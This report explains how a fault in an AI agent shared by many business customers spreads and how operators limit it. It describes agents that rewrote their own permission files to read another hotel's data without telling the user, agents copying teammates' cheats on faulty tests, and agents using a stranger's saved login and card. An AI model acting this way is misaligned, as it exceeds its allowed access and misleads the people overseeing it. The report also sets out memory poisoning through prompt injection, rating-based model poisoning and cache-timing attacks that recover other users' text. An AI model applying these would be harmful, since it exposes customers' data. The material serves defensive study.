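# Limiting the damage when one AI agent serves many customers

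## What is a shared agent, and what is its blast radius?

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to carry out tasks. It acts by calling other programs, known as tools, which can look up records, send messages, change files or move money. Definitions vary, and *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used agents, uses four criteria instead of a single definition. A system had to work with little human oversight, pursue a high-level goal through several steps, act on its surroundings as well as converse, and cope with instructions that leave the details open. In practice, this meant making at least three tool calls without a person's help and having write access to a computer. The index leaves out agents confined to one field, such as legal analysis, though many of the agents sold to businesses are of that kind.

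A shared agent is an AI agent that serves many customers from common parts. A customer (engineers say "tenant") is an organisation with its own account and data, and the operator is the company that runs the agent. Fin, for example, is a customer-service agent that answers queries by chat, email and phone, and runs on its maker's own model, Apex. Salesforce, a business-software company, agreed in June to buy Fin's maker for about $3.6 billion and plans to bring the agent to companies of all sizes (Salesforce, 2026). If a retailer and a bank both buy an agent like Fin, each gets its own account, but both accounts usually run on the same model and much the same software.

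Operators share one agent among many customers mostly for economic reasons. *Agents meet multi-tenancy*, a chapter in a guide from AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, compares this with giving each customer a dedicated agent. A shared agent brings economies of scale, lowers costs, and lets the operator manage one system and release new versions often. It can also learn from the experience of all its customers, whereas a dedicated agent learns only from its own. But this shared learning is a risk too, because a harmful lesson from one customer can spread to others in the same way as a useful one.

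### The parts, from the servers up

The lowest layer is the servers, the data-centre machines on which everything else runs. Customers usually share them, and the operator keeps each piece of work separate. AWS's *Building multi-tenant agents with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) describes a service that starts a small virtual machine, a computer simulated in software, for every session. *The OpenHands Software Agent SDK* (2025) presents a toolkit for building agents that uses containers, a lighter kind of partition, and gives each running agent its own file system. Agents in separate containers still share the keys for calling the model, the tool servers and the store of secrets. The paper leaves a full security audit of use by many customers to future work.

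Customers who share machines also compete for capacity, even when no data passes between them. A "noisy neighbour" is a customer whose heavy use slows the others down. AWS's *Enforcing tenant isolation* recommends usage limits wherever customers share something, including the agent's entry point and its calls to the model.

Customers may also share the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model responds. Microsoft's *Architectural approaches for AI and machine learning in multitenant solutions* lists three options: a model for each customer, one model for all, or a common model that the operator tunes further on each customer's data. Training a model for each customer takes more computing power with every customer that joins. AWS recommends that most operators start with a shared model, and lists automatic updates for every customer as one benefit, but a bad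 update would also reach every customer automatically. Sharing also extends across operators. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all the agents in their index depend on three families of models, GPT, Claude and Gemini, so a flaw in one family could appear at several operators at once.

The harness is the software around the model: its instructions, memory handling, tool connections and default settings. Operators usually run one harness for all their customers. Its faults can be hard to foresee because it contains assumptions about the model. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks too early as it approached the limit on how much text it could take in, so the company's engineers added resets to the harness. Claude Opus 4.5 did not behave this way, which made the resets useless. This mismatch did little damage, but a harmful one would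 have reached every customer on that harness as soon as the model changed.

Salesforce had a related problem internally. Saraf's *Creating a Multi-Tenant AI Agent Platform Handling 7K+ Sessions Without Cross-Team Interference* describes an older design in which all the company's agents ran within one planning program. A faulty change to one agent could break others, so even minor changes required testing the whole system. The replacement lets each team run and release its own reasoning software on a common platform, which handles 14,000 to 15,000 requests a day.

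An agent's memory is what it keeps from earlier work, usually in a common store with a partition for each customer. AWS distinguishes five levels of memory: the session, the user, the customer, the type of agent, and a global level that all customers share by design. The partitions are often only labels. Saraf explains that on Salesforce's platform, every item's storage key contains a customer label and a session label, and each read or write checks them. The documents that an agent searches can be partitioned the same way. *Securing the Agent* (2026) reports a test of server-side checks on which documents a search may return. The checks eliminated leaks between customers and added only about 19 milliseconds to each search.

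Tools come with credentials, the keys and passwords that let the agent act in another system. Customers often share the tool software, but each should have its own credentials. AWS's *Shared infrastructure, isolated tenants* gives the example of an agent shared by clinics and hospitals. For each user, the agent gets credentials that expire after 15 minutes and give access only to that user's part of the memory. Anthropic keeps some credentials in a vault outside the space where the model's code runs. A separate program fetches them when a tool needs them, so neither the model nor the harness handles them.

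The case for such measures is that a model under someone else's influence may request the wrong customer's data. *The Stochastic Deputy* (Baig, Gillani and colleagues, 2026) tested tools that take a customer's identifier as an input and check whether the caller may use it. In 41 trials that gave the agent a plausible pretext, it tried 26 times to reach data outside its proper scope. The tool served all 26 requests, although its check worked as designed. The paper's remedy removes the identifier from the tool's inputs and ties each request to a verified credential, enforced in a layer beneath the agent.

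Each customer's own settings, such as its business rules, content filters and enabled tools, are at the top. AWS's *Introducing and applying tenant context* notes that not every part of an agent needs a version for each customer, and operators often set rules by price tier instead. In AWS's clinic example, basic-plan customers can look up patient histories only between 8 a.m. and 6 p.m., while premium-plan customers can do so at any hour. A mistake in the basic plan's rule would affect every clinic on that plan, though each might think the problem was with its own account.

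### Three layouts and their costs

Operators can keep all these parts separate for each customer, share them all, or mix the two. AWS's *Agent deployment models* calls these arrangements silo, pool and hybrid.

The separate layout gives each customer its own agent, memory and tools. It offers the strongest isolation and makes audits and billing simpler, but the operator has far more to run. Axonius, a cybersecurity company with hundreds of isolated customer environments, chose this layout, according to ZenML's *Multi-Tenant AI Agent Deployment with Secure Isolation Using Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026). Dedicated agents fitted its existing system. For most operators, full separation is harder to justify. AWS's *AGENTPERF07-BP01 Design efficient multitenant agent deployment models* treats fully separating every customer, regardless of need, as a mistake that wastes resources.

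The shared layout is the cheapest to run, and AWS says it may be the only workable one for an operator with many small customers. Some of the savings go into testing, because customers are now isolated from one another by access rules instead of separate machines. The operator also needs extra monitoring to measure how much each customer costs.

Mixed layouts can give dedicated resources to customers who pay more, or they can share some parts of the agent and separate others. Google Cloud publishes a design that takes the second approach for the business units of one large company. Each unit has its own agent and data, but all units share an entry point, security checks and access to the model. Tool servers can be separate or shared. Separate servers provide the best isolation but take more work to run, while shared servers depend on the system reliably passing along each user's identity.

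Separate copies protect data better than they protect against a bad release. A hundred dedicated agents with the same model and harness will have the same defects. AWS also advises operators to manage and deploy all their agents from one place, which is efficient but means one command can put a faulty version into every copy. Separation limits this damage only if the operator updates the copies at different times. Cells, which are complete copies of a service that each handle some of the customers, make this possible. AWS's *What is a cell-based architecture?* gives the basic reason for using cells, which is that a failure affects fewer customers.

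### Three kinds of fault

Suppose a shared agent has started issuing refunds it should have refused, and one customer complains. The right response depends on where the fault is and whether it can spread.

The fault may be local. For example, the customer may have written an ambiguous refund rule or given the agent wider permissions than it needed. No other customer has that setting, so the operator can switch off or restrict the agent for this customer alone (a per-customer stop) and help correct the setting.

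In cross-customer spread, a fault starts at one customer and reaches others through something they share. A false "lesson" about refunds in a common memory could spread this way. A noisy neighbour also affects other customers through a shared resource, but only by slowing them down. Once a fault has spread, stopping the agent at the first customer is not enough. The operator also has to close the shared path, then find the other affected customers and repair the damage.

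A common-cause fault is a fault in a shared part that affects many customers without spreading from one to another. If a new model version interprets refund rules too generously, isolating customers from each other does not help, because each copy of the agent makes the error independently. The operator has to return to the previous version (a rollback) or stop the agent for everyone who has the new one.

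### Measuring the damage

Blast radius is how many customers a fault harms, and how badly, before someone stops it. As a formula:

**blast radius = customers affected × harmful actions per customer-hour × severity × hours until the stop takes effect**

A customer-hour is one customer using the agent for one hour. Severity is the harm from a single action, measured on whatever scale the operator chooses, such as money. If every action counts as 1, the product is a count of harmful actions. The hours run from the first harmful action until the agent actually stops, including the time before anyone notices a problem.

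*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) defines blast radius more narrowly, as only the records, accounts, systems or dollars an action can reach. The paper multiplies this by the probability of a harmful action and by severity to get expected harm. It also reduces severity by the chance of detecting the harm in time and repairing it, an adjustment that is useful in the wider formula too. If an action does $1,000 of damage, and the operator catches it in time in 80% of cases and can repair half of those, the expected loss is $600.

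Reliability engineers have long used a formula much like the wider one. In *Know thy enemy*, a guide from Google's engineers, Brown estimates the yearly loss from a risk by adding the time to detect a failure to the time to repair it, then multiplying by how often the failure happens and by the share of users it affects. Brown warns that most of the inputs are guesses and recommends aiming for the right order of magnitude. The same caution applies to agents, where severity is probably the hardest factor to estimate.

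A hypothetical operator shows how these factors combine. It has 1,000 customers, and its agent performs 200 tasks a day for each of them, or about 8,300 tasks an hour in total. If a faulty update reaches every customer and causes a harmful action in one task in 1,000, the agent takes about 8 harmful actions an hour, or 50 if it runs for six hours before it stops. A trial release gives a new version to a small share of customers first. If only 10 customers have the faulty version, the agent takes about half a harmful action on average over the same six hours.

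These figures assume that work arrives evenly around the clock. If it all arrived within an eight-hour working day, the rate during those hours would triple to about 25 harmful actions an hour. Real operators can also be much larger. EconoTimes' *Salesforce Raises Revenue Outlook as AI Use Grows in Fiscal Q3* (2026) reports that Salesforce's AI agents and features handled 7.2 billion tasks in one quarter, which is more than 3 million an hour. Many of those tasks may be minor, but at that volume even a very rare error happens often.

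The 50 harmful actions would also be spread thinly across customers, so a common-cause fault can easily look like a few dozen unrelated local ones. Each customer of the invented operator would see a harmful action about once every five days. After six hours, roughly 950 of the 1,000 customers would have seen none, and most of the others would have seen only one.

With cross-customer spread, the number of affected customers changes from hour to hour, so the operator has to count them for each hour and add up the counts. If a fault starts at one customer and the number affected doubles every hour, the first six hours produce 63 customer-hours of exposure (1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32). Over the same six hours, a local fault would produce 6 customer-hours, and a faulty update to all 1,000 customers would produce 6,000. After ten hours the spreading fault has produced 1,023 customer-hours, and in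 the eleventh hour it reaches every customer.

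## How can one customer's input change what the agent does for another?

In a shared agent, a fault is most likely to spread from one customer to another through a memory that several customers' sessions read, a credential that opens several customers' data, or training on users' ratings, which changes the model for everyone. Agents can also copy habits from one another if they can see each other's work. Data can also cross between customers through faulty caches and servers, regardless of what the agent reads. None of this requires a break-in, and often every part of the system works as designed.

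### Memory that several users share

An agent with long-term memory looks up relevant notes from earlier work when a new request arrives. If several people's notes go into one store, a note that was right for one person can be wrong for another. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *No Attacker Needed*, call this unintentional cross-user contamination and illustrate it with a patient database. User A asks the agent to count patients "last year", and the agent correctly answers 0. User B asks the same question but explains that "last year" means the past 12 months, for which the correct answer is 2. The agent saves B's definition in the shared memory. User C then asks A's question, word for word, and the agent answers 2. This is wrong because C meant the calendar year, but C has no reason to suspect the error.

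To measure how often this happens, the researchers ran each later user's task with and without the earlier user's entry in the shared store. They wrote 34 entries by hand, each reasonable for the person who supposedly made it, and paired each with up to three later tasks on a related subject. The agent could do all the later tasks correctly with a clean store. The contamination rate is the share of later runs whose outcome changed because of the entry. Two of the test sets, MIMIC-III and eICU, contain hospital records, which the agent searches by writing code. The third simulates a workspace on Slack, a workplace messaging service, where the agent sees everyone's full request history.

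With no attacker involved, the contamination rate was 57% on Slack, 60% on MIMIC-III and 71% on eICU. Some entries changed the meaning of a term, such as "last year". Others changed how the agent processed results, such as rounding costs to whole numbers because one user had wanted that. A third group changed the agent's procedure. On Slack, one user asked for a count of activity and approved the agent's suggestion to skip messages with links, which are usually automated. When a later user wanted everyone ranked by total messages, the agent skipped messages with links again and got the ranking wrong.

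Yang and colleagues also tried having a language model clean each entry before storage. The model kept the reusable content and removed personal preferences and local definitions, or stored nothing if it could not separate the two. Contamination fell from 57% to 6% on Slack and from 71% to 33% on eICU, but only from 60% to 41% on MIMIC-III. Cleaning worked better on Slack because its shared history is conversation, so removing the offending sentence leaves the agent nothing to copy. In the hospital databases, each entry also includes the code that answered the earlier question, and cleaning did not reliably fix that code. A rounding rule could be removed from the text but remain as a command in the code. Procedures were the hardest to remove because they shape a whole program instead of one line. On MIMIC-III, cleaning reduced that kind of contamination only from 44% to 41%.

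Many of these failures would be hard to notice. On eICU, nearly all were confident wrong answers. On MIMIC-III, the agent returned no answer in 41% of failures, which the user can at least see. When errors are silent, people take longer to stop the agent, so the damage spreads further.

These rates do not apply directly to separate customers. The users in these tests belong to one organisation and use a system meant to pool their memory, and the agent ran on GPT-4o, now an old model. Yang and colleagues also chose entries and tasks that could clash, so their figures measure how often the agent goes wrong when a clash is possible and are weak evidence of how often clashes arise. Still, the same errors could occur in any memory that all customers share by design, such as the global level in AWS's scheme. Two departments of one hospital might disagree about what "last year" means, but clashes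 may be more common between unrelated companies, which could easily disagree about what counts as a refund, an active account or an urgent complaint.

A false lesson does more damage when more customers share the memory that holds it. Suppose the hypothetical operator has 1,000 customers with 200 tasks a day each, 2% of tasks concern refunds, and a false lesson about refunds spoils one in ten of those. The agent mishandles about 400 refunds a day if the lesson is in a global memory, but about two every five days if it stays in the memory of the customer where it began.

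Newer models may be more careful about whose information they use, at least with passwords. In *Whose Credential Is It?*, Liu and colleagues (2026) filled a shared memory with 763 logins belonging to 99 simulated users. For 85% of the apps a task required, the notes the agent retrieved included someone else's login, but the agents rarely used one. DeepSeek Flash used another user's login in none of 60 runs when the notes described past sessions, and in 3 of 60 when the notes presented the logins as facts about the current user.

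The same researchers then built a stress test in which the memory's only login for one app belonged to someone else but was worded as the user's own record. All seven models tested, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, used that login in 80% to 94% of runs, and they changed the other person's account in up to 43%. In one run, the agent bought earbuds with a stranger's saved card and passed all nine automatic checks, so an operator that measured only completed tasks would have counted the run as a success.

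Naming the owner in each note cut misuse from 92 to 1 of 305 paired runs. A wrong name brought much of the misuse back, so the name has to come from a verified login. Only splitting the store by user kept the agent from seeing other people's logins at all, which is why So and colleagues regard the labels as a second layer behind access control.

### Planting a false memory on purpose

An attacker can do deliberately what User B did by accident. The usual method is prompt injection, which means placing text where an agent will read it and obey it as an instruction. If the agent also saves the text, the attack can continue long after the original message is gone. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email that falsely claims the user wants outgoing invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but an agent with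 memory might save the claim as a preference and leak every invoice from then on.

*MemoryDojo* is a benchmark of 155 task sequences, each with one planted text, run on five memory systems. All five were susceptible, though to very different degrees. Tailoring the text to each system raised the attack's success by about 2% to 31%. *MemoryDojo* distinguishes two ways a planted text can last. The original entry may stay in the store, or the agent may act on it and save a record of what it did. Saving that record creates new entries with the same content, so deleting the original no longer helps.

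*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested six classes of attack on two agent systems, and the attacks succeeded about half the time on average. Agents that saved and looked up memories more readily were easier to poison. Existing defences against prompt injection gave only partial protection, because many of them look for suspicious instructions, while a false claim contains no instruction and can look just like a true one.

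The aftermath of a successful attack is perhaps more worrying. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *After the Attacker Leaves*, planted a single instruction and tracked the agent over five later sessions. Models differed greatly in how often they saved the instruction. In the tests that used long-term memory, GPT-5.4 saved it in 8% of cases and Qwen3-235B in 67%. Once saved, its effect did not fade over the five sessions, because each session started from the same unchanged file. Three of the models were also told that they could inspect their memory files and remove suspicious entries, but none removed or corrected anything. An operator therefore cannot count on a poisoned memory losing its effect over time, or on the agent removing it.

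These benchmarks measure planting and persistence, but not spread between customers. Xu and colleagues tested personal assistants, and Dash and colleagues explicitly exclude memory that several users share. Evidence for such spread comes from MINJA, an earlier attack that Yang and colleagues describe as close to their own work. An attacker with no special access got false records into a shared memory just by sending the agent ordinary queries, and the agent could later act on those records for someone else.

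Cleaning up a shared memory also requires removing the entries derived from the bad one. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) discusses an experiment in which an agent repeatedly built new skills out of old ones. Removing the harmful original skills recovered little of the lost performance, while removing everything descended from them recovered more, but not all of it. To undo a poisoned entry, an operator needs a record of which entries came from which, and of which customers' sessions used them.

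### Credentials that cover several customers

Even if the agent keeps a separate memory for each customer, it may still hold a credential that opens several customers' data. For example, a hotel group might give its agent one login for all its hotels, and an operator's own support agent might be able to open every account.

Security engineers have long worried about the "confused deputy", a program with wide powers that someone with fewer powers tricks into using them. Baig and colleagues argue that agents are a harder case, which they call the stochastic deputy. Such a deputy has three features:

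- It has authority over more than the current request needs, and it chooses which part of that authority to use.
- Its choice can vary even when the input is the same. Testing can show that failures are rare but cannot show that they are impossible.
- Instructions and data reach it through the same channel, so anyone who can put text in front of it competes with the user's own instructions.

An ordinary program requests data for the customer its code specifies, and an attacker has to change the code or steal a credential to alter that. An agent can request data for whichever customer is suggested by the text it reads. If the agent's credential covers that customer, the server's check passes and the server returns the data. One successful injection can therefore reach every customer the credential covers, whichever one the agent was working for.

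A worked example shows how much this matters. Imagine 40 customers who each receive one injection attempt a month, and suppose that 1% of attempts succeed and that a successful one reads everything within reach. The expected number of customer exposures a month is then:

**exposures = attempts × success rate × customers per credential**

If an agent serves 40 customers and an injection has a 1% chance of succeeding through each one in a given month, credentials that each cover one customer give an average of 40 × 0.01 × 1 = 0.4 customer exposures a month. A single credential covering all 40 gives 40 × 0.01 × 40 = 16. Each customer's monthly risk rises from 1% to about 33% (1 − 0.99⁴⁰, if the attempts are independent), because an attacker can also get in through any of the other 39. A better filter against injections would lower both averages, but the shared credential would still lead to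 40 times as many exposures.

Baig and colleagues tested this with agents whose login covered three hotels but whose task concerned only one. In the version described earlier, the tool let the model name the hotel and fulfilled all 26 requests for another hotel's data. Given a plausible business pretext, Claude requested another hotel's data in all 18 of its trials, while the three GPT-5.6 models did so in none of their 15. But Claude refused all 26 of the cruder attacks, which used fake system commands or instructions hidden in the data, while an older GPT model and Gemini obeyed the fake commands every time. A model that resists one kind of attack may be vulnerable to another, and the next model version may reverse the pattern.

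Telling the agent never to look at other hotels worked in all 33 trials, but with so few trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as 10%. The protection also lasts only as long as the instruction stays in place and nothing else in the text outweighs it.

The researchers then removed the hotel field from the tool, so the model could no longer specify another hotel in a request. In 56 trials with the same pretext, no such request went through the tool, but in 12 of them the agent got the other hotel's data anyway. The test setup stored the agent's permitted scope in an ordinary file, which these agents could edit. They rewrote the scope or created a new one, then called the tool again, and none mentioned this in its answer to the user. Removing the field is therefore not enough if the agent can write its own permissions. The remedy is to put the scope in a cryptographically signed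 credential, which the agent cannot forge, as the researchers' production design does.

In these trials, some agents also picked up the session file of a neighbouring trial, and the log then recorded their actions under that trial's name. An operator that relied on such a log to find where a fault began could easily stop the agent for the wrong customer.

Separate copies of a service do not protect customers if the same key opens all of them. In October 2025, a researcher at the security company AppOmni reported a flaw of this kind in the AI platform of ServiceNow, whose software handles companies' internal support requests. According to The Hacker News (2026), the flaw could let someone with no login impersonate a user and do whatever that user was allowed to do. ServiceNow updated most of the copies it hosts on October 30. There was no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw, whereas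 attackers did use the tokens stolen from the chat agent Drift earlier that year.

ThaiCERT's *Critical AI-Driven Vulnerability Discovered in ServiceNow Could Lead to Full System Compromise* (2026) traces the vulnerability to the way ServiceNow connected its new AI agents to an older chatbot. An attacker with little more than a target's email address could use the agents to gain full administrative control. BeyondMachines adds that the same secret protected the connection for every customer. Someone who learned it at one customer could presumably have used it at the others.

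### Ratings that change the model for everyone

Companies that train models often collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users and use them to train the next version. They have tended to consider this low-risk because they assumed that thousands of ordinary ratings would outweigh a few malicious ones. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *LLM Hypnosis*. Their attacker could only write prompts and rate the answers, like any ordinary user. The researchers mixed the attacker's ratings with a large set of normal ones, trained a small model on the mixture and questioned it.

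When a tenth of the ratings came from the attacker, the model chose a false statement about an invented animal on 65% of multiple-choice questions, up from 5%. It chose a false financial headline 81% of the time, up from 34%. The number of bad ratings mattered more than their share. A hundred of them had a measurable effect, and when the researchers diluted these with 10,000 normal ratings, the model still chose the false headline 73% of the time. The researchers suggest that the normal ratings don't cancel the bad ones because the bad ones all push in one direction, while the normal ones push in many unrelated directions. If this also holds for larger models, having more customers gives an operator little protection. A customer whose agent performs 200 tasks a day could supply 100 ratings within a day.

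The attack was much weaker on open-ended questions. The model mostly answered from what it had known before, and in a preliminary test in which half of 10,000 ratings were malicious, it gave false answers only 16% of the time. Insecure code was the exception, as the model wrote the insecure pattern in 60% of its answers to open coding problems after training on the bad ratings. Hillel and colleagues think it is easier to make a model prefer something it can already do than to teach it a new false fact. That would make agents more vulnerable, because they mostly choose among actions they already know, such as granting or refusing a refund. However, the models had only about 7 billion parameters, far fewer than leading commercial models, and companies may screen ratings in ways that the researchers could not test. Scores on a standard test of general ability barely changed after the attack,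 so an operator that checked only such scores would probably have missed it.

Ratings can shift a model's behaviour even when every user is honest. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026) uses an experiment and a simulation to examine how politically one-sided feedback can move a model towards the users who give it. In the simulation, people tend to choose the model closest to their own views, and each model adapts to its users' average feedback, while another term pulls it back towards a neutral position. Feedback from business customers can be just as one-sided. If nine in ten of an operator's customers are retailers who reward quick and generous refunds, training on their ratings could also make the agent more generous when it works for a bank. OpenAI had a related problem in 2025, when GPT-4o flattered its users after an update.

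An operator can pool its customers' experience without retraining the model. *SkillClaw* (2026) describes a system that collects sessions from many users' agents and uses them to update a shared library of skills, which are written procedures that the agents follow. What one user's agent discovers can then help everyone. The case for pooling is that a single user seldom provides enough evidence to tell a general improvement from a personal quirk. Pooling is a reasonable answer to the "last year" problem if a lesson has to hold up across several customers before it enters the library. But a bad lesson that gets in reaches every customer, and an operator may not think of an updated skill as a new version that needs a trial release.

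Once a customer's ratings have altered the shared model, the operator has a common-cause fault. It should roll back the model and also remove those ratings from the training data, since the next version may otherwise have the same fault.

### Agents that copy each other's shortcuts

Agents can also learn bad habits from other agents' work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments, with about 20,000 agents, on how cheating spreads. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The rules prohibited tampering with the tests or writing code aimed at specific test inputs, and required agents to report any task they could not complete. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass anyway.

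In Vaid's experiments, 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then put them in teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats did not stop all the copying. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

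Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating, especially when they came early. In the networks, cheating reached 12% after three rounds with warnings, compared with 30% when the honest agents stayed silent. If the system had already accepted the cheat, most agents cheated despite a warning.

The results depend heavily on the model. Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, whereas Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat and instead reported the faulty test in all 84 trials where it could see an accepted cheat. The habit also did not persist much without the record. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat on a new problem later in the same conversation (70% against 32%), but the difference nearly vanished when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes (39% against 32%). None of the 3,055 agents in the networks cheated on the second problem. Agents seem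 to cheat mainly because they can see the example, which would make hiding a bad example more useful than labelling it as bad. Vaid did not test whether removing rejected cheats from the record stops the spread.

Agents working for different customers normally don't see each other's work, so they can't influence each other in this way. One agent could see another's work if the operator keeps a shared store of past solutions, as in *SkillClaw* or in a global memory. This could also happen outside the operator's platform, for instance when a manufacturer's agent and a supplier's agent work in the same code repository. Vaid lists repositories, team records and shared memories as possible channels.

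A shared store that admits any solution that passes an automatic check deserves particular caution, because it marks those solutions as accepted, and agents copied solutions with that label most readily. Suppose a support agent finds that closing a complaint without solving it still counts as a success. If the store saves this as a good solution, agents serving other customers may start doing the same. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests.

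### What separation closes and what it leaves open

Separating each customer's memory and documents closes the most direct route between customers, as long as something other than the model enforces the separation. Before *Securing the Agent* added the access checks described earlier, document search returned another customer's data in 98% to 100% of attempts, because search tools rank documents by relevance, regardless of who may read them. Letting the model decide who may see what is much less reliable than such checks. *PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) studied accidental leaks between users of shared agent systems and found that better system design reduced them, but even the best models could not reliably keep information to the users entitled to it.

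If each signed credential covers only one customer, an injection can affect only that customer, though the harm to them may still be severe. Some users, such as the manager of a hotel group, need access to several accounts. The operator can issue them a narrower credential for each task, so that an agent working on one hotel cannot open the other hotels' accounts.

Separating customers' data does not stop one customer's ratings from affecting another, because all customers still share the same model. *Securing the Agent* describes a design that controls which documents enter the model's prompt, but acknowledges that the design cannot control what the model learned in training. An operator could refuse to train on customers' ratings, tune a separate model for each customer at much greater cost, or limit how many ratings each customer contributes. The effect in Hillel and colleagues' experiments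 depended on the number of bad ratings, so a fixed maximum per customer would probably work better than a maximum percentage, which allows more bad ratings as the total grows.

Customers also send each other files, and their agents read them. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) simulates assistants that have private memories and no direct contact, but whose users exchange ordinary documents. In the larger simulations, a planted instruction spread to 60% to 80% of the assistants, through chains of up to eight hand-offs. The main version of the attack needed assistants that could send files to an outside service, so an operator can block that version by restricting outside connections. Separating accounts does not stop the instruction from spreading, because the customers share the files themselves.

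## Can customers' data cross through the servers beneath the agent?

Data can cross between customers even if each has its own memory and credentials, because their requests usually run on the same model servers and pass through the same caches and network connections. Neither the agent nor its customers can see these shared systems. A fault in them exposed ChatGPT users' data in 2023, and researchers have since found other ways for data to cross, on test servers and live services.

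### Why a fast reply can give away another customer's text

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it computes intermediate results, called keys and values, which it reuses for every later token. These results depend only on that token and the ones before it, so two prompts that begin with the same words produce the same results up to the first difference. A server can store the results in a key-value cache and avoid recomputing them when another prompt begins the same way.

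In an example from *I Know What You Asked* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), one user writes "Imagine you are an IT expert and tell me how to install Windows", and another writes the same sentence ending in "Linux". The server only has to process the last word of the second prompt. If the second prompt began with a different word, the server could reuse nothing from the first, even if the rest were identical.

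OpenAI charges a tenth of the normal price for cached text on most of its newer models. Sending the same text ten times then costs about 2.15 times as much as processing it once, instead of 10 times as much. Shared agents benefit more from caching than most software does, because every request starts with the operator's long instructions and tool descriptions.

Cached text also takes less time to process, which causes the leak. Someone who wants to know whether another customer has sent a certain text can send it too and time the reply. Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama (2026), in *The Illusion of Local Privacy*, measured the time difference on four small models. Depending on the model, the first token of the reply took an average of 20 to 318 milliseconds to arrive if the start of the prompt was in the cache, and 786 to 2,998 milliseconds if it was not. For each model, the two sets of times never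 overlapped, even over a home internet connection to a distant server. Some providers make the attack even easier by including a count of cached tokens in each reply for billing.

Learning only that a text is in the cache can be harmful, because the text could be a company's confidential instructions or a particular contract. An attacker can also guess a secret one word at a time. If a secret has n words and each word has k possible values, guessing the whole secret at once takes up to kⁿ attempts. If the attacker can use the cache to check each word separately, it takes at most k × n. For eight words with four candidates each, that is at most 32 guesses instead of 65,536.

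Wu and colleagues turned this into an attack on SGLang, a program for serving one model to many users, by using the order of replies instead of their speed. SGLang gave priority to waiting requests that matched the most cached text, so when the attacker sent several candidates for the next word, the correct one moved ahead in the queue. An attacker who knew the template of a prompt could recover a user's gender, age, weight and height with 60 requests. The attack recovered all or part of the user's input 99% of the time when the attacker knew the template, and succeeded 95% of the time when the attacker had no background knowledge.

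These were simulations with one older model, Llama2-13B, on a single graphics processor. Real services may be harder to attack, because heavy traffic pushes old entries out of the cache before the attacker finishes guessing.

### Shared caches on live services

Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 commercial model providers in September and October 2024. They sent prompts of 5,000 random letters from one account, then sent prompts with the same first 95% from a second account and compared the reply times with those for entirely new prompts. At seven providers, including OpenAI, Microsoft's Azure and Perplexity, all users shared the same cache.

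At OpenAI, a model that converts text into numbers for searching shared its cache between organisations. The chat model Gu and colleagues tested, GPT-4o mini, shared its cache only within an organisation. They reported the problem to the providers in October 2024 and waited at least 60 days before publishing. At least five providers made changes, such as ending the sharing between organisations or correcting their documentation.

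OpenAI now keeps each organisation's cache separate, and Anthropic's *Prompt caching* describes the same rule. But a model provider treats an operator as one organisation, however many customers the operator has. Unless the operator takes further steps, all its customers' data can end up in one cache.

In *KeyPooling*, Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested whether customers' data can cross through relays, services that pass many customers' requests on to model providers. They set up five open-source relay programs so that two customers shared one provider credential. On all five, one customer could detect text that the other had sent, with both OpenAI and Anthropic as the provider. None of the programs gives each customer a separate credential by default.

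The same thing happened on OpenRouter, a large commercial relay. Sun and colleagues found reads across accounts on 12 of 28 popular models. One other model showed no such reads on the route they tested, and the remaining 15 were inconclusive or untested. On one route, they detected the other account's text in all five trials using OpenRouter's own provider credentials, but in none of the five where each customer supplied their own. This suggests that the leak came from OpenRouter's pooled credentials, since a cache the provider shared among everyone would have leaked in both cases.

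On another live route, Sun and colleagues recovered an eight-word secret, choosing each word from four candidates. This took 258 requests, half of them for a control run without the secret. Longer word lists are much harder. Choosing each word from a list of 2,048 would take 98,370 requests, and two runs with eight candidates per word had to stop because one reply missed the cache. They withheld the names of several relays because disclosure was still under way in August 2026.

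A finished agent probably gives an attacker less control and information than a relay does. Relay customers write the whole prompt and can often see how many tokens came from the cache. An agent's customer usually writes only part of the prompt, and to get a cache hit, any earlier text specific to another customer would have to match exactly. Customers can still measure reply times, although cache hits may be harder to detect that way if the agent takes several steps before replying.

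Operators can separate their customers' caches in a few ways. On its own platform, Anthropic also keeps a separate cache for each workspace, a subdivision of an organisation's account. According to Sun and colleagues, an organisation can have at most 100 workspaces, so the hypothetical operator with 1,000 customers would still have to put about ten customers in each. OpenAI lets an operator attach a key to each customer's requests, and recommends this to help prevent probing. In Sun and colleagues' trials, one customer detected another's text in all three attempts when both used the same key, and in none of three when the relay derived the key from each customer's verified identity. The relay has to set the key itself, because an attacker who can choose a key can copy someone else's.

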